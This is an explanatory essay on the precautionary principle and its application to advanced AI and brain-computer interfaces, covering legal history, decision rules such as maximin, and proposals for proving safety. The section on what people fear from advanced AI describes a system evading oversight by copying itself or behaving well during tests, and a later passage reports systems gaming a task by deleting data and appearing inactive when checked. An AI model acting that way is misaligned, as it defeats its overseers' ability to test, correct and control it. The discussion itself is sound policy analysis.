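# The precautionary principle applied to advanced AI and to joining human minds with machines

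## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for guarding against serious harm before anyone has established how likely the harm is or what would cause it. It began in environmental law, and governments have since applied it to chemicals, food safety and public health. Critics call it unscientific and say it slows progress, while defenders see it as a way to protect people from dangers too complex to prove in time. The same debate now covers two technologies whose dangers are hard to measure, the most capable AI systems and devices that connect brains to computers.

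The precautionary principle addresses what regulators should do about a suspected hazard while studies are still under way. Leaving a suspect substance on sale in the meantime is also a decision. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, reports of injuries from radiation go back to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and a comparable warning about CFCs, the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer, to 1974. The agency says officials tend to wait because the costs of acting are tangible, come soon and fall on known parties, while the harm from failing to act is vaguer and usually comes later. Its cases are all hazards that proved real, however, so they don't show how often early warnings are right, which would require counting the false alarms too.

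Lawyers distinguish prevention, which deals with dangers that people already understand, such as a leaking fuel tank, from precaution, which applies before people understand the danger. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* follows the economists Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich in describing prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better science.

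### From German air law to the European treaties

The principle's German name is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from *Vorsorge*, which means foresight and has also come to mean precaution. Jeffrey Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle's modern history to West Germany's technical instructions on clean air of 1964, which later became part of the Federal Pollution Control Act of 1974. The act allowed only unavoidable emissions. Under such a rule, a factory may not emit smoke it could avoid emitting, even if nobody has proved that the smoke does harm. Sweden had moved in the same direction with its Environmental Protection Act of 1969. According to the OECD, Swedish authorities did not have to show that an impact would occur, and a mere risk could justify a ban unless it was too remote.

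The idea entered international agreements in the 1980s, partly through agreements among the North Sea countries. In 1987 their ministers accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they promised to act on persistent and toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". *The precautionary principle* (Didier Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for members of the European Parliament, quotes both passages. The 1990 promise goes much further because, taken literally, it requires no proof at all, whereas the ministers had previously agreed only that they need not wait for perfect proof.

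The Earth Summit at Rio de Janeiro gave the principle its best-known wording in June 1992, and the Maastricht Treaty brought it into European law the same year. Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now says that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle", but the treaty does not define the principle (European Union, 2012). The same article requires the Union to take account of the potential benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The European Commission added criteria for using the principle in 2000, and in 2002 an EU court described it as a general principle of Community law that puts health, safety and the environment ahead of economic interests. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* notes that in practice it now also covers consumer policy and food. According to Bourguignon, it is still disputed whether the principle binds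 all states as a general principle of international law.

### Rio and Wingspread compared

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) calls on states to apply the precautionary approach widely, as far as their capabilities allow. Its more important second sentence says that if the damage could be serious or irreversible, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify putting off "cost-effective" measures against environmental degradation.

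The other standard text came from a smaller meeting. In January 1998, the Science and Environmental Health Network convened 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. The network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) contains their statement. They agreed that people should take "precautionary measures" against any activity that threatens to harm human health or the environment, even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They placed the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity.

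| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in question | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to health or the environment |
| Effect of uncertainty | Gives no reason to delay | Does not remove the duty to act |
| Measures | Cost-effective ones | Precautionary ones, with no mention of cost |
| Burden of proof | Left open | On the proponent of the activity |
| Addressed to | States, according to their capabilities | Companies, governments, communities, scientists and individuals |

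The main difference is that Principle 15 is worded as a prohibition and the Wingspread sentence as a duty. Under Principle 15, a government may not decline to act because scientists still disagree, but it may decline because the measure costs too much or because the money would do more good elsewhere. Under the Wingspread sentence, once there is a threat, somebody must take measures, and the person who wants to go ahead with the activity must supply the evidence.

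Rio and Wingspread are the usual examples of the weak and strong versions. In the weak version, lack of full certainty is not a reason to delay protective measures. In the strong version, a plausible threat of serious harm is itself a reason to restrict an activity until someone shows that it is safe. Wingspread fits the strong definition imperfectly. It is broader because it omits the word "serious", and looser because it specifies no remedy or standard of proof. Bourguignon distinguishes three readings of the principle: uncertainty does not justify inaction; uncertainty justifies action; and uncertainty makes legislation necessary until the absence of hazard is proven. Rio fits the first. Wingspread's opening sentence is close to the second, but its sentence about the burden of proof brings the whole statement closer to the third.

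How much the principle demands depends on what a burden of proof is. Whoever bears the burden must produce evidence, and loses the argument if the evidence falls short. The burden need not require certainty, and *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the idea that it does as a common misconception. On its account, the proponent has to show safety up to some threshold, where previously the opponent had to show harm up to some threshold. The Wingspread organisers invited the misreading by writing in their announcement that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness", a guarantee no engineer could honestly give for a bridge.

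### Harm, evidence and remedy

Every version of the precautionary principle, weak or strong, needs three things specified before anyone can apply it: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what remedy follows. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel calls these the harm condition, the knowledge condition and the recommended precaution, and he calls the set a tripod. In one of his sample versions, the mere possibility that an activity will cause irreversible harm is enough to ban it. Another version requires some scientific evidence that the activity will cause irreversible harm, and the remedy is to substitute a feasible alternative if one exists.

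What the precautionary principle requires depends heavily on how its unspecified terms are filled in. In a hypothetical case, a company wants to sell a new solvent. One study in rats suggests that it causes permanent kidney damage, two others show no damage, and no toxicologist can explain how the solvent would cause it.

- Under Steel's first version the regulator bans the solvent, because irreversible harm is plainly possible.
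- Change only the evidence, from "possible" to "accepted by most toxicologists", and the solvent goes on sale.
- Change only the remedy, from a ban to a warning label and a further study, and it goes on sale with a label while the company pays for more rats.
- Change only the harm, from permanent injury to the extinction of a species, and the kidney study has no bearing on the matter.

The solvent and the studies are the same throughout. Two officials can both accept the precautionary principle and still disagree about every product they review, and much public argument about the principle is actually about how to fill in one of the blanks. A catastrophe version of the principle covers only outcomes from which recovery is impossible or very unlikely.

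The three parts should also fit each other. Steel calls this proportionality and splits it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a remedy must not also rule out that remedy. This is his reply to the charge that precaution forbids everything, including precaution itself. Efficiency means that, among the remedies that pass this test, the cheaper is better. Alan Randall, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, adds that the more information a remedy is likely to produce, the less evidence a regulator should need before adopting it. Some remedies, such as the further study in the solvent case, provide information as well as protection.

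### A rule for choosing

Philosophers also disagree about what kind of rule the principle is. On the most familiar reading, it is a rule for choosing between options, which makes it a rival to the ordinary tools of decision theory.

Those tools depend on what the decision-maker knows. Under risk, the probabilities of the outcomes are known, as in roulette. Under uncertainty, one can list the outcomes but cannot reliably give their probabilities. Theorists speak of ignorance when even the list has gaps. Under risk, the usual guide is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Cost-benefit analysis applies the same idea to public policy by comparing all of a measure's expected gains with all its expected losses. Analysts usually put a money value on both, even for lives and landscapes, by estimating what people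 would pay to have them or accept as compensation for losing them. The method is hard to apply under uncertainty because it needs probabilities that are not reliably known.

Maximin is the rule that picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It requires a ranking of outcomes but no probabilities. An example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows its weakness. Option A yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly; option B yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks A, because 6 is better than 5. But if things go well 99 times in 100, the expected value of A is 6.99 and that of B is 14.9, so choosing A looks timid. For this reason, defenders of maximin such as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limit it to special circumstances.

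Nor is it obvious that maximin is always the protective choice. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagined a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Iron acetate might save it, at some cost to the land animals that drink there. One group of scientists thinks that the treatment will work, another that the lake will recover by itself, and a third that it will die whatever anyone does. Put the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5:

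| | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 | 5 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 | 7 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. A rival rule, minimax regret, favours the treatment. It measures how far each option could fall short of the best one available in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hansson held that maximin gives the precautionary answer here, because adding a chemical could make a bad situation worse. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Anyone who wants to use the principle to choose between options therefore has to say which kind of caution it requires, because "better safe than sorry" does not specify one.

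### A rule about evidence, and a rule of procedure

Some philosophers read the principle as a rule about evidence rather than a rule for making choices. On this reading, it governs how much proof regulators should want before they treat something as dangerous. Regulators can raise a false alarm by restricting something that proves harmless, or miss a warning by failing to restrict something that proves harmful. Researchers traditionally guard harder against claiming an effect that isn't there, the equivalent of a false alarm, because a false finding leads to errors in later work, but a drinking water regulator has reason to guard harder against missed warnings.

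Toxicologists have long added a safety margin when setting limits for people. They take a dose that animals tolerate and divide it, usually by 100, so a tolerated dose of 50 milligrams becomes a limit of half a milligram. The margin allows for what nobody has measured, and using it doesn't imply that people are 100 times as sensitive as the animals. Adding a margin this way also helps answer an objection from John Harris and Søren Holm, who argued that giving extra weight to alarming evidence would distort our picture of the world over time. That happens if scientists adjust what they believe, but the distortion is much smaller if they report the evidence as they find it and officials then add a margin that is public and open to revision.

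On the remaining, procedural reading, the principle governs how people reach a decision but leaves the decision to them. Rio makes good sense this way, as a ban on one argument for delay. Steel points out that an official cannot use a rule of this sort to choose whether to limit arsenic in drinking water to 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. The rule can only exclude methods of deciding that stall whenever the science is unfinished. Wingspread is also partly procedural. Its participants wanted an "open, informed and democratic" process that involves the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing. A company could still receive a permit at the end of such a process.

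Steel wants one principle that works in all three ways. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols prefers several principles, each for a different class of threat, and has drafted one that covers only catastrophes. Her approach is somewhat less general, but it makes it much harder to hide what a principle leaves unspecified.

### What people fear from advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. Developers build such a system by training a very large network, adjusting its internal numbers until its output scores well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They then test it, but tests cannot cover every situation, so even the developers have an incomplete picture of what the system will do.

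The most far-reaching fear is that an AI system will pursue something its makers did not intend and people will no longer be able to correct it or switch it off. The usual argument starts with training, which rewards success at tasks. A system may pick up an aim that matches the reward during training but departs from it elsewhere. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more computing power, money and access, and harder to achieve after a shutdown. A capable enough system would therefore tend to evade oversight, for instance by copying itself to other machines or by behaving well whenever it detects a test. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, because people might then be unable to regain control. Sceptics doubt several steps of this argument, in particular that training produces stable aims that carry over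 from one situation to another.

Another fear is that an AI system, even one without unintended aims, could give someone who wants to kill a great many people the expertise they lack, above all by troubleshooting the steps where amateurs fail in making a pathogen or chemical agent. Materials and laboratory skill remain obstacles, and experts disagree about how much AI lowers them. The other main concern is large-scale cyberattack. Systems that find flaws in software and write code to exploit them could attack power grids, hospitals and banks at the same time, faster than engineers can make repairs. Defenders can use the same ability to find the flaws first, so a restriction could reduce safety in some ways while improving it in others.

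Decision theory calls a danger a risk when its probability is known, and these dangers fit that definition to different degrees. Insurers can estimate at least something from the long record of cyberattacks. The record of deliberate epidemics is thin. Humanity has never permanently lost control to a machine, so any estimate of that probability rests on argument and on indirect evidence from tests and smaller incidents.

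### What a brain-computer interface is

A brain-computer interface is a device that records or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. Nerve cells signal to one another with small electrical pulses. Electrodes pick up these pulses, a chip turns them into numbers, and a program called a decoder translates the numbers into a command. The decoder must first be trained on each user. A person who cannot move an arm tries to move it left, right, up and down while the computer records, and the program finds the pattern of activity that goes with each attempt. After that, trying to move the arm moves a cursor on a screen.

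Electrodes in a cap on the scalp need no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. Electrodes on the surface of the brain or inside its tissue give a much sharper signal, but implanting them requires an operation that can cause bleeding or infection, and scar tissue may weaken the signal over the years.

Most current uses of implants are medical. People with paralysis have used them, mainly in research trials, to type, move a robotic arm and speak through a synthetic voice. Devices that send signals into the nervous system are older and far more common. Deep brain stimulators ease the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants pass sound to the auditory nerve. Similar hardware could also be used for enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's abilities. Human-machine integration goes further, connecting a person's nervous system with computing devices so closely that they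 work as one system. Current implants are far from that, since they record from a tiny fraction of the brain's roughly 86 billion nerve cells. The physical harm they can do falls first on one patient, who has usually agreed to the operation.

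## The case for avoiding the worst outcome

People can recover from most regulatory mistakes. If an agency approves a harmful solvent, it can withdraw the product later, and a court can order the manufacturer to compensate the people injured. Neither remedy is possible after human extinction, and the catastrophe version of the precautionary principle rests on that difference. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, the risk theorist Taleb (2014) would invoke the principle only where the possible harm is systemic rather than local and could end in total, irreversible ruin. In such cases he puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity and wants near-certainty that it is safe.

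Limiting the principle this way doesn't explain why anyone should give up a large benefit to avoid a disaster that will probably never happen. The usual explanation comes from a theory of justice.

### Gardiner's core principle

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. He argued that they should follow maximin, which means choosing the rules under which the worst position is least bad. He thought maximin made sense when people cannot say how likely the outcomes are, care very little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and would risk an outcome they could hardly accept if they chose differently. He did not recommend it for everyday decisions.

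Stephen Gardiner carried this reasoning over to public policy in 2006, and he added that the feared outcome must be realistic. He called the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four conditions for using it:

- Nobody can reliably say how likely the possible outcomes are.
- The decision-makers care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
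- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two options. With option A, you either get $100 or get shot. With option B, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, you should choose B, because the extra $50 isn't worth an unknown chance of death. If you knew the chance of getting shot was one in ten million and B almost always meant the slap, A might be better. Gardiner thinks buying insurance fits the same pattern, and so does climate policy, because the cost of stabilising emissions is large but looks manageable beside the damage it could prevent.

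*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his rule captures the core of precaution. It sketches several precautionary practices from navigation that together match people's intuitions better than his single rule does. Gardiner's rule could still be the right one for catastrophes, even if it doesn't cover every kind of precaution.

### Where maximin and expected value disagree

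Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new technology. Allowing it is worth +100 if it turns out safe and −10,000 if it turns out catastrophic. Restricting it is worth +20 either way, because people keep a safer but less useful version.

| | Technology is safe | Technology is catastrophic | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Restrict | +20 | +20 | +20 |

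A government that follows maximin restricts the technology, since +20 is better than −10,000. It does so whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a billion.

A government that follows expected value needs the probability of catastrophe, p. Allowing the technology is worth 100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p, which simplifies to 100 − 10,100p. Restricting it is worth 20. The two are equal when p is 80/10,100, or about 0.8%. At a probability of 2%, allowing the technology has an expected value of −102, so a government would restrict it under either rule. At 0.5%, the expected value is +49.5, so a government that follows expected value would allow the technology, while one that avoids the worst outcome would still restrict it.

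Anyone who is confident that the probability is above 0.8% can therefore restrict this technology on ordinary cost-benefit grounds, without a precautionary principle. Maximin changes the decision only when the probability is lower or when nobody knows whether it is above 0.8%. Gardiner's conditions are meant to identify cases where nobody knows.

### Advanced AI under Gardiner's conditions

The lack of reliable probabilities is clearest for loss of control over AI. The Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks whether the chance that AI will produce horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for answering. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, raises a similar difficulty about slowing AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might only delay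 better lives for millions of people. The probabilities of AI's everyday harms are much easier to estimate, since auditors can count, for example, how often a lending program wrongly turns people down.

Extinction and permanent subjection to machines are plainly unacceptable outcomes. But Gardiner's argument also needs restriction to guarantee an acceptable minimum, which is harder to establish. The +20 in the example is guaranteed only by assumption. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, point out that because Rawls was constructing a thought experiment, he could define both options exactly. Climate policy has no single decision-maker, nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system would look like, and some of the remedies may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Much of this applies to AI. "Restriction"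 could mean anything from a licence to a worldwide ban, and restricting companies at home does not give a government control over laboratories abroad.

Philosophers have several names for the requirement that a threat be realistic. According to Jeroen Hopster, Henry Shue calls it an anti-paranoia requirement, while J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson use the legal term *de minimis*, from the maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. They all want to stop people from demanding precautions against any catastrophe they can imagine. David Resnik, whose version the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would ask for scientific arguments that the threat is plausible, such as arguments from analogy or precedent. He allows that a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost certainly won't happen.

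Loss of control probably passes such a test. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) mentions a system that learned to "sort" data by deleting it and another that learned to appear inactive when researchers were checking on it. He also points to the many species that humans and invasive animals have driven to extinction. These precedents make the threat credible, but they are too different from a loss of control over AI for us to estimate its probability from them.

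Requiring a threat to be credible creates a further problem, because someone has to decide whether to assess risks separately or together. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discusses this in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, building on work by Johanna Thoma. Each decision to develop or release a slightly more advanced system may add too little danger to trigger precaution. Suppose each release adds a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and officials ignore anything below 0.5%. They would approve every release, and after 20 the total chance would be about 2%. If they had assessed the 20 together, they would have stopped. Vredenburgh argues that the precautionary principle does not specify which method to use, and that politicians who think short-term will probably assess each release separately. A government could avoid the problem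 by applying maximin without any minimum level of plausibility, but then it would have to guard against every threat anyone can imagine.

### When the gain is very large

Gardiner's condition that there be little to gain is the hardest to meet for AI. Developers and many governments hope for new medicines, faster science and much higher incomes. If G is the value of the technology in the example when it is safe, restriction has the higher expected value only when the probability of catastrophe is above (G − 20)/(G + 10,000).

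| Gain if the technology is safe | Restrict only if catastrophe is likelier than |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.9% |
| 10,000 | 49.9% |
| 100,000 | 90.9% |

Maximin gives the same answer in every row because it doesn't depend on the gain. That seems sensible when the government gives up 80 points, but much less so when it gives up 980 or 9,980. Expected value gives a questionable answer at the bottom of the table, where a government would accept a nine-in-ten chance of catastrophe, largely because the loss is held at 10,000. If the catastrophe is extinction, it also destroys whatever good future the technology could have brought, so the loss should grow with the gain. With a gain of 100,000 and a loss of 10 million, the threshold falls back to about 1%.

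In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) describes technologies with a low or unknown chance of an extraordinarily high payoff as possible "miracles", and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases. If an unknown chance of disaster is a reason to hold back, an unknown chance of a miracle seems to be a reason to go ahead. The maximin rule takes only the chance of disaster into account. Defenders of Gardiner's principle have to explain why that is right when both the disaster and the miracle could be enormous.

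According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred answers that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On his reading, "little to gain" means little in comparison with the catastrophe, and even a cure for cancer could count as little beside extinction. This saves the condition, but a government that accepted it would have to give up any activity with a credible chance of ending in extinction, however much good it did. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) warns that this kind of reasoning could take the time and money from every other project, because existential risks seem to provide almost unlimited reasons to study and respond to them.

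Avoiding the worst outcome is easier to defend where restriction means delay. Suppose the technology would be worth 1,000 if it is safe, and waiting a few years for studies would reduce that by 50. If the studies find it safe, the government allows it and people still get 950. If they find it catastrophic, the government bans it and the outcome is 0. Allowing a safe technology at once gains only 50 over waiting, so there is little reason to take the risk, and the probability of catastrophe above which waiting is better falls from 8.9% to about 0.5%. This defence depends on the studies giving the right answer and on the government lifting the restriction afterwards. It also matters who bears the loss, since the 50 lost to delay could include the life of somebody who needed a new drug that year.

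### Sunstein's narrower case

Sunstein is better known as a critic of strong versions of the precautionary principle, and in *Maximin* he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being. He nevertheless finds it attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them is worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
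- The distribution of outcomes has a "fat tail", which he describes as very bad outcomes being more probable than merely bad ones.
- Officials face uncertainty and cannot assign probabilities at all.

Under either of the first two conditions, a regulator who has done a proper cost-benefit analysis would already want to eliminate the worst case, so maximin at most reaches the same result faster. A fat tail matters because an analyst who looks mainly at typical accidents will underestimate the total danger, but a regulator who knows the shape of the distribution can still include it in the calculation. Only under uncertainty can maximin guide a choice that expected value cannot. Sunstein adds that with either fat tails or uncertainty, the decision is still hard when eliminating the danger would be very costly or would eliminate very large gains.

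In his later paper, which concentrates on uncertainty, Sunstein suggests that maximin might lead to what he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which officials would take elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. He writes that if strong measures against AI's dangers are justified, one reason is that the dangers could be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to the worst cases.

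He does not think uncertainty alone is enough to justify maximin. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they should, but real disputes are about measures that cost a great deal. He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by guarding against it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Under maximin, a government would ban it to avoid losing $10 million, which makes little sense for a country that can easily absorb the loss. If the worst case were the collapse of the country's food supply, the ban would be much easier to defend. Officials can often make this comparison without knowing any probabilities, provided they can say roughly how much worse one outcome is than another.

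Sunstein also imagines a society that faces ten or more possible catastrophes of unknown probability, alongside other hazards that are extremely bad and up to 90% likely. If it spends heavily on each possible catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the hazards that are very likely to occur. A government therefore cannot consider loss of control over AI in isolation, because the money and expertise it spends there are not available for pandemics. Some AI systems might also help with pandemics.

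He ends up closer to Gardiner than his criticisms might suggest. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. He accepts that people may take too many precautions as a result.

### The argument in law

Tokson's article replies to the computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil*, who argued that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate much existing law. In his view, policymakers may use maximin when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify. He argues that AI meets that description, partly because most of the experts in a survey he cites gave a substantial probability to extinction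 or something equivalent. He concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the innovation lost outweighed the harm prevented, even though both are uncertain.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go further and argue that international law already obliges states to take steps to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law. Lawyers still dispute whether the precautionary principle has that status, and this is the weakest point in the argument.

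Both articles call for regulation, but maximin supports regulation less well than Tokson suggests. He backed California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models. Such requirements make a catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. Suppose they cut its probability from 10% to 5% and reduce the gain from a safe technology from 100 to 90. The worst outcome is −10,000 with or without them, so maximin gives no reason to impose them. Expected value does, because it rises from −910 to about −415. A lawyer defending safety rules that leave some danger in place needs a principle under which making a catastrophe less likely counts in a rule's favor.

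### Estimates too unstable to act on

Some economists deny that the kind of uncertainty maximin is meant for exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, a government that allows the technology in the example behaves as if the chance of catastrophe were below 0.8%, even if its officials say they don't know the chance.

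Sunstein replies that a choice can reveal what someone believes without giving the belief any basis. He imagines an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and pay $1,000 if you draw a green one. Whether you accept or refuse the bet, your decision is no evidence of how many balls are blue. Sunstein quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who accepted that one can always get people to state a probability but denied that they should therefore act on it.

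The basis for the estimates matters with AI because two reasonable analysts can reach opposite recommendations, and no existing evidence could show which of them is right. Tokson suggests estimating the chance of extinction in three stages: how likely researchers are to build AI that is more capable than people, how likely its aims are to conflict with human interests, and how likely humanity would then be to die out. Multiplying the three gives the total. If one analyst chooses 50%, 20% and 10%, her total is 1%, and in the example with a gain of 100 she recommends restriction. A colleague who halves each figure gets 0.125% and recommends allowing the technology.

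If the two estimates are averaged, the choice of weights determines which policy is favoured. Equal weights give about 0.56%, which favours allowing the technology, but giving the first analyst four times as much weight as the second gives 0.825%, which favours restriction. The weights are as hard to justify as the original figures. Sunstein makes the same complaint about the old rule that people who know nothing about the probabilities should treat them as equal, calling the rule essentially arbitrary.

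Instability doesn't favour caution by itself, since the true probability could be lower than either estimate. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes Simon Grant and John Quiggin on one possible reason for caution. A regulator sometimes has to choose between an option with well-understood consequences and one that depends heavily on "unknown unknowns". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks will understate the harm from the less familiar option. People disagree about whether most surprises from AI will be unpleasant, since an AI system could also design an unexpected vaccine. A stronger reason for caution is that a government can, at least in principle, lift a mistaken restriction, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

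Officials often can't give a single probability but can agree on a range, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. If they agree that the probability of catastrophe is between 1% and 5%, they should restrict the technology in the original example, because the whole range is above the 0.8% threshold. If they agree on 0.02% to 0.05%, they should allow it. The estimates leave the decision open only when the range includes the threshold, as a range from 0.1% to 10% does. Sunstein thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, though he adds that exotic cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

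This also removes an apparent contradiction in Tokson's article, which defends expert estimates but appeals to a rule for people who have no reliable ones. A rough estimate can show that a threat is credible even if it is too unreliable to multiply by −10,000.

### Caution without maximin

Focusing only on catastrophe can lead to strange choices even when the probabilities are known. Martin Peterson examined a rule under which people should always prefer the option less likely to end in catastrophe and be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two licensing schemes each carry a 1% chance of catastrophe. The first offers a 90% chance of large benefits and a 9% chance of small ones, and the second reverses those figures. Anyone would prefer the first, but Peterson's rule ranks them equally. Stewart proves that this kind of conflict remains even if people cannot compare every probability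 or every value. He acknowledges that a defender of precaution could drop the part about indifference, but he also extends Peterson's second result, which concerns a version of the rule without it.

A less extreme rule would set a floor. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, who asked people to choose principles for distributing goods. Most participants wanted the highest average, provided that nobody fell below a decent minimum. A government could likewise rule out any technology policy that might end in catastrophe, then choose the remaining option with the best average outcome. If a strict licence were worth +60 when the technology is safe and −5 when it is not, maximin would still favour the restriction worth +20. With a floor of −50, the government could choose the licence. But when no option rules out catastrophe, a floor, like maximin, does not favour options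 that make it less likely.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way around that difficulty. It distinguishes aversion to ambiguity, which is a reason for caution when probabilities are missing, from risk-avoidance, which gives more weight to worse outcomes even when the probabilities are exact. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and that people can give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. Suppose a government knows that the chance of catastrophe in the original example is 0.5% but weighs it as heavily as expected value would weigh a 2% chance. It would restrict the technology, although expected value favours allowing it. It would also have a reason to adopt safety rules that halved the danger, and could still accept a small enough danger for a large enough gain. It would have to defend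 the amount of extra weight, but would no longer have to claim that nobody knows the odds or that there is little to gain.

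## The case for requiring proof of safety before building

A government needs evidence to weigh the dangers of a new AI system, and the developer holds most of it. The developer chose the training data, ran the tests and can look inside the system. If officials have to prove that the system is dangerous, the developer has little reason to look hard for danger, because anything it finds can only count against it. Requiring the developer to prove that the system is safe gives it a reason to pay for better tests, because missing evidence delays the product.

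Lawsuits also give companies a reason to be careful, but a company can't pay more than it owns, so a harm of $100 trillion costs it no more than one that merely bankrupts it. People who accept this reasoning want developers of the most capable systems to show that those systems are safe before releasing them, as drug companies must with new drugs. Some want developers to show this before the system is built.

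### What shifting the burden can mean

"Burden of proof" can refer to who must produce the evidence, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive, or how strong the evidence must be. A law can change one of these without changing the others. Suppose a company has trained a model that might help an amateur make a pathogen. A law could require the company to test for this and publish the results, yet let it release the model unless officials show that it is dangerous. The company would have to produce the evidence, but it could still release the model if the results were inconclusive. A stricter law would keep the model off the market until officials were satisfied that it was safe, so inconclusive results would prevent its release.

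Even the stricter law may require little if its standard of proof is low. If the tests leave a 5% chance that the model gives an amateur real help, it passes a standard of "more likely safe than not" but fails one that tolerates only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 bill

The demand first reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared, independently audited safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted the required confidence to rise with the size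 of a system's possible effects.

That is a demanding standard, but the letter's footnote cites a weaker one as precedent. It is a principle of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". A car meets that test, although nobody would call driving safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter also doesn't specify whether the pause should continue if the protocols aren't ready after six months. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May 2023, but no pause followed.

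The Future of Life Institute's next statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and there is "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would have no end date, so it would stay in force for as long as scientists remained divided. The signatories included Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them.

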